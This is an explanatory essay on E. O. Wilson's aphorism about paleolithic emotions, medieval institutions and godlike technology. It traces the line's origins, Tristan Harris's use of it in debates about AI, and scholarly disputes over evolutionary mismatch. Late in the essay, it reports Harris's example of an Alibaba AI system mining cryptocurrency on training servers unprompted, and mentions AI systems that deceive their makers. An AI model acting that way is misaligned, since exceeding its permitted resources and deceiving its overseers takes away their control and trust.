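# "Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions, godlike technology": E. O. Wilson's aphorism in the AI debate

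## What did Wilson say, and what did he mean?

"Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions, godlike technology" is the short form of a remark that the American biologist Edward O. Wilson (1929–2021) made at Harvard University in September 2009. Wilson was describing what he saw as humanity's main problem. People still feel and react much as their Stone Age ancestors did, they run their affairs through organisations many centuries old, and they hold powers that people once credited only to gods. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, later made the aphorism common in talks about social media. It is now often quoted in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), usually to support a mismatch diagnosis, the claim that humanity's main danger comes from emotions and institutions that lag behind its technology.

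Wilson began by studying ants. He moved on to sociobiology, the study of the biological basis of social behaviour in all animals, including people, and later campaigned for the conservation of species. His 1975 book *Sociobiology* led demonstrators in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to demand that Harvard fire him. According to Quanta Magazine (2019), the quarrel died down only after *On Human Nature*, his popular book on the same ideas, won a Pulitzer Prize in 1979. Most of his books argue, as the aphorism does in brief, that nobody can understand humanity's future without natural history and evolutionary theory.

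### The evening of September 9, 2009

Wilson made the remark in Sanders Theatre, at the end of a public conversation with James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. Robert Krulwich, a science correspondent for National Public Radio, moderated. Later accounts often get the occasion wrong. The You On AI Encyclopedia's *Paleolithic Emotions, Medieval Institutions, Godlike Technology* places it at the Harvard Museum of Natural History, and other pages call it a debate. The museum sponsored the evening, but its announcement, *Looking Back, Looking Forward* (2009), billed it as "A Conversation" at Sanders Theatre.

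Calling it a debate is easier to excuse. In the 1950s Watson had dismissed biologists like Wilson as "stamp collectors", and Krulwich played up the old feud. But the two men had made peace long before, and Watson said that evening that they had nothing left to fight over, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Wilson, Watson reflect on past trials, future directions*.

Most people who quote the remark follow the wording in Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*. Krulwich asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. Wilson answered, "Yes, if we are honest and smart." He then said "the real problem of humanity" was that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology." He called this "terrifically dangerous" and said it was nearing a point of crisis.

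A second reporter, Whitney, recorded the remark slightly differently. *Scientists Recount Their Shared Pasts*, Whitney's report for the student newspaper, has "Middle Age institutions" and "god-like technologies", and puts the crisis "in the coming decades". The Gazette's reporter left the remark out and covered ambition, microbes and Watson's hopes of a cure for cancer. It would be unwise to base an argument on Wilson's exact words that night. The substance is much more reliable, since both reporters who recorded the remark give the same three parts in the same order, followed by the same remedy.

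People who quote the line alone leave out both that remedy and Wilson's "yes". Wilson said that a couple of generations earlier philosophers had abandoned the huge questions of where humans come from, who they are and where they are going. He thought people would be on very thin ground until they answered those questions rationally. He was explaining what stood in the way of a good outcome that he thought possible, but the remark reads as a judgment on humanity when the quotation ends at "dangerous".

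### Earlier and later wordings

Three years before the 2009 aphorism, Wilson published a similar line in *The Creation*, a book written as a letter asking a Southern Baptist pastor to help save the living world. In it he imagined a wiser intelligence describing humanity as a "chimera", the mythical beast made of parts from different animals, composed here of "a mix of Stone Age emotion, medieval self-image, and godlike technology". Quotation sites such as Quotewise reproduce the passage without naming the book, but *Chimerical Humanity, Ants, and a Letter Back to E.O. Wilson* (Stallings, 2015), a Christian reply to the letter, quotes it from *The Creation*. In the fuller text on Quotewise, Wilson adds that the mixture leaves the species unresponsive to the forces that matter most for its long-term survival.

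Wilson was trying out other forms at the same time. At a New York Public Library event a week after the book appeared, he blamed the state of the planet on science and technology, "the Paleolithic obstinacy of human beings", and an inadequate global ethic (transcript, *E. O. Wilson in Conversation with Ira Flatow*, 2006). He introduced this with "I like to say", so he was probably already in the habit of saying it.

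In April 2010, seven months after the evening with Watson, Wilson returned to Sanders Theatre to lecture on biodiversity. The Harvard Gazette (2010) reported the same emotions and institutions, but gave the last part as "godlike power over the natural world". Two years later the aphorism appeared near the start of his book *The Social Conquest of Earth*. The Washington Independent Review of Books' *The Social Conquest of Earth* quotes the sentence, which begins "We have created a Star Wars civilization" and then lists the three parts, with "Stone Age" in place of "Paleolithic". In the longer extracts in Friedemann's *Where do we come from, who are we, and where are we going?*, Wilson goes on to say that people "thrash about", are confused by the mere fact that they exist, and are a danger to themselves and to the rest of life.

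Wilson expands on the emotions in *The Meaning of Human Existence* (2014), where he calls the trouble with them the "Paleolithic Curse". A Boston University blog quotes his definition, and OpenMind's *We recommend “The Meaning of Human Existence”, de Edward O. Wilson* (2014) reproduces the passage at length. The curse is a set of genetic adaptations that worked well for hunter-gatherers but are "increasingly a hindrance in a globally urban and technoscientific society". Biologists use the term evolutionary mismatch for a trait that helped an organism in the environment where it evolved but serves it badly after the environment changes. The symptoms Wilson lists include an inability to stabilise government above the level of a village, submission to "tribal organized religions", an addiction to tribal conflict, and a self-absorption so complete that people keep destroying the natural environment.

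The last of the well-known versions is Wilson's talk for the website Big Think, *What Is Human Nature?* The E.O. Wilson Biodiversity Foundation's *E.O. Wilson’s New Book, “The Origins of Creativity,” Examines the Relationship* dates it to October 4, 2017. In the talk, which was about creativity, Wilson finally gave examples of the medieval institutions: "banks and religions". He again called humanity "a chimera of evolution", an archaic species in transition, but this time he did not mention danger or a coming crisis.

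In Wilson's versions of the aphorism, the emotions are always from the Stone Age and the technology is nearly always godlike, but the middle part changes from a self-image to a global ethic to institutions. A self-image is a belief about what humans are, an ethic is a set of rules for conduct, and an institution is an organisation with members, money and powers. A person could hold a modern view of human nature and still live under an outdated legislature. Anyone who uses the aphorism to argue for reforming government therefore relies on the part Wilson changed most.

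### Forerunners

The contrast between a lowly animal and its exalted powers goes back at least to Charles Darwin. *The Descent of Man* (1871) ends by crediting humanity with a "god-like intellect" that has worked out the motions of the solar system, but says the human body still bears "the indelible stamp of his lowly origin". Wilson put that passage at the head of his 2005 essay *Intelligent Evolution*, and a year later, in *The Creation*, he applied "godlike" to technology. He probably took the adjective from Darwin, though the dates are the only evidence. Darwin used it to praise a capacity to understand, whereas Wilson used it to describe a capacity to act, in a species that he thought did not yet understand itself.

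Wilson's forerunner on institutions, which Darwin's sentence doesn't mention, is the American sociologist William Ogburn. In *Social Change* (1922), Ogburn gave the name "cultural lag" to the tendency of customs and institutions to adjust more slowly than technology. His best-known example was factory accidents. Machinery was maiming American workers in large numbers by the 1870s, but the states kept applying an older law of employers' liability, made for small workshops and simple tools, and began to pass workers' compensation laws in earnest only around 1910. That lag ended after about forty years. Cultural lag is a claim about rates of change and doesn't depend on a theory of human nature. Wilson's aphorism adds such a theory, which makes it more pessimistic, because instincts evolve much more slowly than legislatures can change laws.

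Nuclear weapons made the thought a moral one. In a speech for Armistice Day in 1948, General Omar Bradley, then chief of staff of the US Army, called the world one of "nuclear giants and ethical infants". He complained that people knew more about killing than about living. He gave no biological reason for this, and in his view people could presumably mature ethically, as infants grow up.

### What the three parts meant to Wilson

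Wilson used "emotions" to mean more than fear and aggression. In the 2005 essay, he defined human nature as the inherited responses and propensities that all people share. These formed under the far simpler conditions in which the species spent more than 99 percent of its existence. They influence what people learn but don't determine what they do. *E.O. Wilson's The Meaning of Human Existence* (García Landa, 2015) gives one of Wilson's examples: people easily develop a phobia of snakes, although cars are more dangerous to them.

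He also thought that the inheritance was divided against itself. In his late books natural selection works on two levels at once. Inside a group, selfish individuals do better than altruists; when groups compete, groups of altruists defeat groups of the selfish. Humans carry impulses from both contests, so that, in a formula Wilson himself thought risked oversimplifying, individual selection "promoted sin, while group selection promoted virtue". Many biologists reject the appeal to group selection, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Edward O. Wilson’s New Take on Human Nature* pointed out in a review of the 2012 book. Whether or not the theory is right, it matters for reading the aphorism. Wilson's Stone Age emotions include generosity and loyalty, and he traced tribalism, which he feared most, to the pleasure people take in belonging to a group. The trouble comes from the attractive half of human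 nature as well as the ugly half. (Whether these emotions really date from the Paleolithic, and how far they have changed since, is a separate question.)

When Wilson called something medieval, he was usually thinking of religion. In the 2005 essay he complained of a "prehistoric and still-regnant self-image of humanity", meaning chiefly the belief that God made humans and watches over them, and warned of a "toxic mix of religion and tribalism". Banks appear only in 2017, without explanation, and government only in the remark about villages. He hoped people would eventually leave organised religion. In the 2005 essay he proposed a humanism based on science as the "effective antidote" to that mix, and in the 2014 book, in a line that García Landa quotes, he wrote that the best way to live is "to free ourselves of demons and tribal gods". But he was willing to work with believers in the meantime.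 He told the New York audience in 2006 that scientists who attacked religion head-on misunderstood human nature and the deep roots of faith. He had written *The Creation* because he believed that recruiting even a tiny fraction of religious Americans could tip the balance for conservation.

Wilson traced the damage done by technology to the start of farming, ten to twelve thousand years ago. Paleolithic people, he said on the same occasion, had done little harm to their surroundings, but each major advance since farming began had allowed denser populations and the conversion of more wild land. He did not conclude that people should give up technology. He thought there were too many of them to go back, and he took the information revolution as evidence that a society could use less energy and material while living better. With a sounder ethic, he thought, science and technology could help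 to end the trouble they had caused. When a questioner worried that environmentalists saw humans as greedy and out of control, Wilson called that "a rather grim and unfair picture" and said that *Homo sapiens* was his favourite species.

Wilson was still hopeful in the 2014 book. Just before the passage on the Paleolithic Curse, he wrote that people "are not wicked by nature" and could turn the Earth into a paradise, or be well on the way to one, by the end of the century. Scientific American's *E.O. Wilson's Thrilling Prophecy of "Paradise" on Earth* quotes the lines. He proposed the same means he had named to Krulwich. "Only wisdom based on self-understanding, not piety, will save us," he wrote, and he wanted schools to teach prehistory alongside ordinary history. Although he expected that people would soon be able to redesign their own genes, he did not want to change the emotions themselves,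 and he favored "the preservation of biological human nature as a sacred trust".

This is a weak remedy for so large a problem. A person can know why snakes are frightening and still be frightened, and Wilson said little about how better self-knowledge would lead to better banks or parliaments. He came closest to explaining how in 2006, when he told the library audience that important political change in a democracy comes from below. As people grew more aware of the threats, they would demand action, and leaders would follow.

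Wilson was warning about the loss of species, and none of his versions of the aphorism mentions artificial intelligence. Whitney's report ties the 2009 remark to climate change and biodiversity, and the 2010 lecture was entirely about biodiversity. In 2006 he had called the impoverishment of the living world the problem that would matter most to people a hundred and even a thousand years later. He said that about one species in a million went extinct each year before humans, and that by a very conservative estimate the rate had since risen a hundredfold. If nothing changed, he estimated, it could reach ten thousand times the old level within the century, with half the known species of plants and animals extinct or close to extinction.

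## How did the line enter the debate about AI?

Tristan Harris applied Wilson's remark about humanity and the living world to computers. Harris had studied at a Stanford laboratory for persuasive technology. In 2013, while working at Google, he sent ten friends a manifesto asking the company to respect its users' attention. The manifesto spread through the firm, and Google gave him the title of design ethicist. In February 2018 he founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against products designed to capture attention.

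### A slogan for social media

Harris settled on Wilson's line while looking for better language. *Tristan Harris*, Thompson's 2019 profile for WIRED, describes months of brainstorming in which Harris hung sheets of paper around his office and filled them with phrases. Harris thought the public was hearing about separate scandals, over data, fake news and addiction, and that nobody was asking what caused them all. He found an answer in Wilson's three parts. Thompson wondered whether someone who believed that powerful companies were destroying the species ought to fight back with more than "a sharpie and a thesaurus". Harris replied that language creates momentum and pressure. He had some grounds for saying so, since Mark Zuckerberg had already adopted his earlier slogan, "time well spent", as a goal for Facebook. But a line that unites many complaints can be useful to a campaigner even if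 it is a poor theory of human nature.

In April 2019, as the profile came out, Harris opened *Humane*, a presentation to people from the technology industry, with Wilson's line. He called it "kind of the problem statement of humanity" and used it to argue that addiction, polarisation, election manipulation and teenagers' poor mental health all had one cause. People were waiting for machines to surpass human strengths, he said, and had missed the earlier point at which machines overwhelm human weaknesses. He compared this to magic, where the performer needs to know only people's weaknesses. Companies that make their money by selling attention have to compete to exploit these weaknesses, in what Harris called a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". He called the result "human downgrading": shorter attention, weaker relationships and less ability to agree, at a time when problems such as climate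 change required more agreement.

AI was part of this argument from the start. Harris said that YouTube keeps a "voodoo doll" of each user, a model built from past clicks, and tests videos on it to find the ones that will hold the person's attention longest. He said that recommendations drove 70 percent of the billion hours that people spent on YouTube each day. In his best example, which used data then about two years old, 20 percent of Google's search results about the flat Earth favoured the idea, compared with 35 percent of YouTube's search results and 90 percent of its recommendations. He added that YouTube had since fixed that problem. The figures are good evidence that a system built to hold attention can push people towards nonsense, but much weaker evidence on whether the weakness it exploits is Paleolithic.

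Harris hardly discussed medieval institutions in his 2019 talk. He blamed artificial social systems, overwhelming AI and "extractive" incentives, all of them recent. He returned to Wilson's line only at the end, when he said that people should embrace their Paleolithic emotions and upgrade their medieval institutions, and that they would then have the wisdom to wield godlike technology. He said this required only about a thousand people to change what they were doing, and that many of them were in the room.

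In December, Harris (2019) made the case to a general audience in the New York Times, in *Our Brains Are No Match for Our Technology*. He argued that "Paleolithic brains" are not built to seek truth. Information that confirms a belief feels good and information that challenges it doesn't, so a company that gives people more of what they click on will divide them. He called a civilisation trapped in this way "maladapted for its own survival". His solution was close to Wilson's. He wrote that humans are the only species able to notice the mismatch and could therefore reverse it, and he quoted the ancient advice to "know thyself". But he wanted designers to use this self-knowledge to build technology around human limits, whereas Wilson had wanted schools to teach it.

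### "The AI Dilemma"

In January 2023, people inside AI laboratories phoned Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin, Harris told the podcast The Great Simplification three years later. The callers said that a large jump in capability was coming, competition between the companies was out of control, and somebody had to alert the institutions in Washington. Harris said he "wasn't really tracking AI" at the time and asked why the people who had long worked on AI safety weren't dealing with it. He and Raskin then interviewed about a hundred people and used the results to write a talk, which they gave to officials, journalists and others in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The Center shifted all its work to AI.

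The best-known version of the talk dates from March 9, 2023, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Wilson's line appears neither in the lightly edited transcript, Harris and Raskin's *The Ai Dilemma*, nor in a fuller one that names the speakers. The Center's page for the talk, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), does not list it among the main points either. It is less clear whether Harris quoted Wilson in a version from that May. In their description of that version, *The AI Dilemma* (Harris and Raskin, 2023), the organisers promise a discussion of what it would mean to "upgrade our institutions", Harris's wording from 2019, but do not mention Wilson.

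The March talk still contains all the ideas behind the line, but with new content. The old part of human nature was now a failure of perception. Harris said that nothing in human evolution on the savanna prepared people to see exponential curves, in which growth feeds on itself and keeps speeding up. Raskin's example was a 2021 forecasting contest with a $30,000 prize. The forecasters, who knew about exponential growth, expected AI to reach 52 percent accuracy on competition mathematics in four years, and AI passed 50 percent in less than one. This shows that even informed people badly underestimated progress on one test, but not that evolution was the cause, because forecasters can also go wrong through lack of data or a poor model of the field.

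Harris used "19th century laws" for the institutions when he talked about companies that compete for an intimate place in a user's life. Raskin called this competition a "race to intimacy" and expected it to follow the race for attention. Harris said that nothing the companies were doing was illegal, or would become illegal under laws that old. Raskin gave a more encouraging example of the same gap. He said nobody needed a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras came onto the market, and then the lawyer Louis Brandeis had to invent one. Brandeis and his law partner Samuel Warren published their argument in 1890, so this nineteenth-century legal idea was itself a response to a new machine.

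Raskin drew three rules from such cases. A new technology creates new responsibilities; if it confers power, it starts a race; and if the competitors do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy. These rules don't depend on Wilson's claim about Paleolithic emotions, because they would also apply to people with modern emotions if each of them stood to lose by holding back. Harris said that social media had been humanity's "first contact" with AI, that humanity had lost, and that chatbots and image generators were the second contact. Because he had come to describe social media as a simple AI system, he could bring his 2019 argument into the debate about AI almost unchanged.

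The talk also offers a reason not to despair about institutions. Harris and Raskin praised the people who entered the nuclear age for waking up and creating the United Nations and Bretton Woods, the 1944 agreement that set up the postwar monetary system. They complained that nobody was building anything similar for AI. Their history is slightly wrong, because the Bretton Woods conference met a year before the first atomic test and delegates signed the United Nations Charter three weeks before it, so neither was a response to the bomb. Harris's other examples are better, since governments did agree to limit nuclear testing and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Still, people built important international institutions within a few years in the 1940s, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that humanity is stuck with medieval ones.

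### The line returns

For the next two years Harris mostly made the argument in other words. In a May 2023 interview with *Issues in Science and Technology*, "The Complexity of Technology's Consequences Is Going Up Exponentially," he described the same mismatch as two lines on a graph, without mentioning the Stone Age. The complexity of technology's effects on society rises exponentially, he said, while wisdom and awareness in institutions and the culture do not, and risk grows in the gap between them.

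Harris also left Wilson out of his April 2025 TED talk, *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation* (Harris, 2025). He argued that giving everyone powerful AI would probably lead to chaos, with floods of faked media and more people able to hack computers or do dangerous biology, while keeping it to a few companies or governments would probably lead to dystopia. He wanted a "narrow path" between them on which power is "matched with responsibility at every level". That November, on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, he urged citizens to start pushing back at once (*We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!*, 2025).

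The aphorism appeared again in full in an interview with Harris on the podcast Modern Wisdom, published in April 2026. "I reference this all the time," Harris said, according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), and he called it an accurate statement of humanity's fundamental problem. He then applied each part to AI. He said that Paleolithic brains don't update well on new information, so when people hear about an AI system that deceives its makers, they think it sounds like science fiction and go into denial. He described the institutions as "medieval institutions from the 18th century". He compared the technology to something from the 24th century crashing down on 21st-century society, a joke he credited to the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra.

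Wilson had kept the emotions and varied the middle of the line, but Harris varied the beginning, describing the inherited weakness as susceptibility to manipulation in 2019, blindness to exponential growth in 2023, and denial in 2026. All three may be real, but they are different failings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A teenager who can't stop scrolling and a minister who can't believe a forecast need different kinds of help. The slip about the 18th century shows that Harris was thinking of constitutions and legislatures, whereas Wilson named banks and religions when he finally gave examples.

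By then people other than Harris were also applying the line to AI. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the writer Tim Urban said he feared how badly AI could go while society was getting worse at being "wise together". The host replied with the line, which he said he thought was Wilson's, and Urban called it a great quote.

### Schmachtenberger's version

In the Modern Wisdom interview, Harris quoted Wilson's line alongside one from Daniel Schmachtenberger, that nobody can have the power of gods "without the wisdom, love, and prudence of gods". Schmachtenberger is a social philosopher who studies risks to civilisation and a founding member of the Consilience Project, which aims to improve public reasoning and develop new forms of collective intelligence and governance for open societies. The Center for Humane Technology introduced him in its podcast episode *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved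 with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021) by suggesting that addiction, disinformation, polarisation and climate change might be symptoms of a single "meta-crisis". The episode notes describe him as a friend and mentor of Harris. He and Harris also appeared together on The Joe Rogan Experience, in *Tristan Harris & Daniel Schmachtenberger*.

Schmachtenberger gave his own version in The Psychology Podcast's *Towards a Radical Cultural Enlightenment*. Exponential technology, he said, is "like the power of gods, at least little gods", and people lack the wisdom, love and prudence to use it well. He argued that wars and side effects cannot keep growing exponentially on a finite planet without destroying the people who live there. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *Steering Civilization Away from Self-Destruction*, he said that outside observers would probably bet against a species that had reached this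 stage and still made decisions much as it did in the Stone Age, "as far as rivalry game theory type stuff". To survive, he said, humans would need rapid progress in "social technologies", ways of organising themselves that can guide and restrain physical technologies.

This is very close to Wilson's line in pairing godlike power with a Stone Age inheritance, but Schmachtenberger doesn't credit Wilson in these passages. Although Wilson published a book called "Consilience", on the unity of knowledge, in 1998, a shared word is weak evidence of influence, so it is safer to treat the connection as a similarity of ideas. Wilson's line is also about emotions, while the Stone Age inheritance that Schmachtenberger describes in the conversation with Fridman is a habit of rivalry, which can lead people to ruin each other even when they are calm.

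Schmachtenberger also gave Tristan Harris the idea that technology can change people's values deeply, which fits badly with the aphorism's picture of a fixed Stone Age mind. Harris told Modern Wisdom that Schmachtenberger had introduced him to the work of the anthropologist Marvin Harris, who held that a society's technology shapes its laws and economy, and through them what it holds sacred. Tristan Harris gave the example of people who yoke and beat an ox every day, who he said cannot go on fully believing that animals are sacred. He feared that AI would likewise teach people to see each other as worthless once the economy no longer needed their labour.

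### What people conclude from it

The line describes a gap but leaves open how to close it. Harris told *Issues in Science and Technology* that this could be done either by slowing down the technology or by speeding up governance.

In "The AI Dilemma" he and Raskin chose the first. They said the AI safety researchers they had phoned most wanted companies "to selectively slow down the public deployment" of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Research could continue, but companies would have to show that a product was safe before releasing it, as the makers of drugs and aeroplanes do, and would be liable if a model leaked and did damage. They answered the objection that America would then lose to China by saying that Chinese developers were often following American work and that open releases helped them catch up.

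This remedy looks weaker now, by Harris's own account. One of his main examples in 2026 was an AI system at the Chinese company Alibaba that, according to its developers, began mining cryptocurrency on the company's training servers without being told to. Delaying public release would not have prevented that. By then, Harris was asking for international limits on dangerous kinds of AI. When asked whether he would pause all model development if he could, he deferred to the people building the models, who he said would prefer to stop and take their time.

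Harris's model for stronger institutions is Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, who used software to find proposals on which divided groups agree. In 2023 Harris suggested putting a hundred citizens in a room with experts for three days to settle one narrow question, such as how to pay artists whose work is used to train AI. By 2026 he was calling for "self-improving governance" in place of self-improving AI. He recognizes that speed alone won't make people trust an institution. When the Biden administration set up a Disinformation Governance Board, critics on social media called it a Ministry of Truth, and it was disbanded shortly afterwards. A citizens' panel might earn more trust, but it would still have to bind companies and rival governments. For that, Harris looks to nuclear arms control, which required people to invent satellite monitoring, seismic detection and international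 inspection, though he admits that AI is a harder case.

Harris and Schmachtenberger both use "wisdom" largely to mean restraint. Schmachtenberger said on The Great Simplification (2024) that the best way to solve a problem is often to remove or reverse something, although markets reward people for making new things. Harris says that no tradition defines wisdom without restraint. His example is a ban on autoplay videos, which he thinks would do a lot of good by itself. He says that no company will give up autoplay alone, because it would lose users to the others, and that only a rule for every company would work. At least in this case, wisdom depends on an institution that can make the rule.

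Donald Clark, who writes about technology in education, drew the opposite conclusion from the line in 2024. He argued that people should accept that technology will do most of what limited humans do now. Harris regards that outcome as the disaster, even if the AI does what its developers intend. He argues that a company replaces its chief executive with a system that earns more, an army does the same with its strategists, and each decision looks sensible on its own, but eventually governments get their revenue from machines and have little reason to listen to anybody.

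## Are human emotions still Paleolithic?

Wilson and Tristan Harris both assume that people today feel much as people felt in the Stone Age. There is a good case for this, which the taste for sugar illustrates. For most of human history, sweet things were mainly ripe fruit and honey, which were nourishing and often hard to get, so people who craved sweetness ate better than people who didn't. People still have that craving now that supermarkets have made sugar easy to get, and it rots their teeth and contributes to diabetes. This is called an evolutionary mismatch.

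Emotions could go wrong in the same way. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selectors" for an animal's inner likes and dislikes. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its sense of taste rejects the berry before natural selection can act by killing the animal. Taste is a reliable guide only while bitter things tend to be poisonous and sweet things nourishing. Fear, anger and the wish for approval may also be rough guides that served people well in small bands and mislead them elsewhere.

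The number of generations since farming began also supports Wilson's view. The earliest known *Homo sapiens* lived about 300,000 years ago, or about 11,000 generations at 27 years each. The first farmers lived about 12,000 years ago, or 440 generations, so about 96 percent of human generations lived before farming. The industrial revolution began nine or ten generations ago, and today's chatbots have existed for less than one. If natural selection needs hundreds of generations to remake an emotion, people are responding to AI with emotions that evolved among foragers, and what Wilson called the "Paleolithic Curse" is real.

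### Persson and Savulescu's argument

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have worked out the mismatch diagnosis more fully than Wilson did. They presented it in the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Unfit for the future*, an article drawn from the book, give a short version, and Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defend it against a critic. The argument runs roughly as follows:

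1. Human moral emotions evolved in groups of no more than about 150 people with simple tools. They lead people to care most about family and friends, to discount the distant future, and to feel little responsibility for harm they do as part of a crowd.
2. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
3. Technology increases the power to harm and spreads it. In the middle of the twentieth century a few states gained the means to destroy the world, and in this century perhaps millions of people will.
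4. In a very large population, a few people will want to use such means. Many more will neglect slow dangers such as climate change, and will vote accordingly.
5. Moral education has had only modest success in more than two thousand years.
6. People should therefore look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and use them alongside education.

They defend the second premise with everyday cases. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Life depends on many conditions at once, and a killer needs to remove only one of them. In the 2011 paper, they list AI in the third premise alongside biological weapons, nanotechnology and cyberterrorism.

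Wilson would have rejected the conclusion, since he wanted to preserve human nature as it is. The philosopher John Harris (not Tristan Harris) did reject it. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, he called Persson and Savulescu pessimistic "to the point of paranoia" about improving people's intelligence, and understood them to want moral enhancement to be "comprehensively mandatory". They replied that they did not want to hold back science or cognitive enhancement, which might be necessary to find moral enhancement treatments in time.

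This reply doesn't solve the problem behind the word "mandatory". If the danger comes from a handful of malicious people, a treatment helps only if it reaches them, and they are the least likely to volunteer. Persson and Savulescu also admit that morally flawed people would have to develop and choose the treatments, and that the research might not deliver in time or at all. They could still be right about the problem even if treatment is a poor remedy.

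### Have people changed since the Stone Age?

Human genes kept changing after farming began. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning, and so did nearly all humans until some of them took up dairying. About a third of the world's adults now still produce lactase, the enzyme that digests it. The gene variants responsible became useful because people herded animals for milk, and they in turn made herding more worthwhile. This is the standard example of gene-culture coevolution, in which culture changes which genes natural selection favours and genes shape what culture people learn. The biologist Marlene Zuk discusses such cases in *Paleofantasy* (2013), where she argues against the idea that humans were once perfectly suited to their surroundings and then stopped evolving.

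Four hundred generations are plenty for a change of this kind. Suppose each copy of a gene variant gives its carrier 5 percent more surviving children. In the simplest model, the ratio of that variant to all other versions of the gene grows by 5 percent every generation. The variant goes from 1 percent of all copies of the gene to 90 percent in about 140 generations, or less than 4,000 years.

But the ability to digest milk is easy for evolution to change. A small change in the DNA keeps one enzyme switched on, whereas a disposition such as fearfulness depends on a great many genes, most of which also affect other traits. Selection can change such dispositions too, but nobody has found as clear an example for fear, anger or loyalty. So Wilson may be right that the emotions have changed little, even though evolution continued, as Zuk says.

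Kevin Laland and Gillian Brown made a different objection in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis* (2006). People change their surroundings to suit themselves. They could move north without evolving fur because they could make clothes and light fires. If humans keep building environments that fit the bodies and minds they already have, their evolution should stay only fairly slightly behind their surroundings. If Laland and Brown are right, one would expect the human population to have grown enormously since farming began, as it has.

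This works best when the people who build an environment also have to live in it. A company designs a video feed to suit itself, which is Tristan Harris's main complaint. An environment can also suit its occupants while harming other people. A gas boiler keeps a family comfortable but warms the climate. Laland and Brown's argument is therefore strong against the idea that modern people are generally maladapted, but much weaker against Wilson's and Harris's particular worries.

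A third objection is to the many popular accounts in which an old emotional brain, or even a reptilian one, lies beneath a newer rational one that struggles to control it. Harris's "race to the bottom of the brain stem" relies on this picture, which Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen attacked in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020). Evolution modified parts that vertebrates already shared rather than adding new layers on top of old ones, and emotion and reasoning do not sit in separate layers of different ages.

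Wilson's line can still hold despite this, because a mismatch requires only that people inherit dispositions, wherever in the brain these are. But it loses some force because, if human emotions are Paleolithic, so is the human capacity to reason, and people designed the atomic bomb and the chatbot with Stone Age brains. The age of an ability evidently doesn't determine how well it works in the modern world.

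### Can moral concern widen?

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell have argued since 2015 that moral responses are much more flexible than the mismatch diagnosis allows. Many societies now recognise universal human rights and have laws against cruelty to animals. These changes came far too quickly for genetic change to explain.

Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, quote at length Buchanan and Powell's explanation of hostility to outsiders. Buchanan and Powell compare it to the armour of some water fleas, which grows only if the fleas detect chemical traces of a predator while they are developing. They think people who grow up amid disease, scarcity and ethnic conflict become suspicious of other groups, while people who grow up safe and well fed are more inclined to include them. They call inclusive morality "a luxury good". If they are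 right, the best way to improve people's morals is to make their lives more secure, and drugs are unlikely to be necessary.

Persson and Savulescu reply that the water-flea comparison covers only part of human partiality, because other parts don't depend on a threat from another group. Parents favour their own children, and no social reformer from Plato onwards has persuaded them to stop. People also care more about one identifiable victim than about a statistic, and more about next year than about the next century.

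They also distinguish what a society declares from what its members do. European Union law requires member states to give "full regard" to animal welfare, but farmers in the EU breed and kill billions of animals for food. Decades ago the United Nations set rich countries the modest target of giving 0.7 percent of their income in aid, but only a few have reached it.

These are good examples of hypocrisy, but they don't show that nothing has changed. A law can protect strangers from people who feel very little for them, and that is an improvement even if everyone still loves their own children best. Persson and Savulescu have since moved somewhat closer to their critics' position. By 2017 they said that biomedical methods are not the only means of moral enhancement and may not be the most important. Buchanan and Powell accept a claim that weak but call it "not a very interesting argument".

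### Old emotions and fixed emotions

Much of this dispute comes from confusing the claim that human emotions have old origins, which is almost certainly true, with the claim that they are fixed or can change only as fast as genes evolve. Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio (2021) point out in *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* that mismatch arguments usually make a case for the first claim and then assume the second.

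An emotion can be as old as the species and still depend on upbringing for what triggers it and how people act on it, because dispositions develop as a child grows up among particular norms and institutions. Wilson's own definition of human nature allowed for much of this, but his aphorism leaves it out, treating emotions and institutions as separate, as if institutions had no effect on emotions.

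Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio also argue that people choose which evolutionary mismatches to point to based on their politics. Their example is the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that a large society had to rely on markets. He warned that an instinct for just distribution, left over from life in small bands, was threatening those markets. Persson and Savulescu tell a similar story about small bands, but they want to strengthen the sense of justice, which Hayek thought was already too strong in modern people. Evolutionary history can't settle their disagreement, which is about what a good society looks like.

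One can reasonably reply that a trait with deep evolutionary roots is more likely to be widespread and hard to unlearn, as the taste for sugar is. But this is only a reason to expect that a trait will be hard to change, and someone still has to check whether it is. Persson and Savulescu found the weaknesses that worry them by looking at how people handle climate change and weapons today, and those weaknesses would be just as dangerous if they had first appeared in 1950.

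### Chatbots and political persuasion

Experiments with chatbots can show how AI influences people, and so test part of Harris's claim that human brains are no match for technology. They can't show how old an emotion is. If AI influences people mainly by exploiting inherited emotional weaknesses, then moving stories, moral appeals and personalized messages should persuade them best.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values, and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

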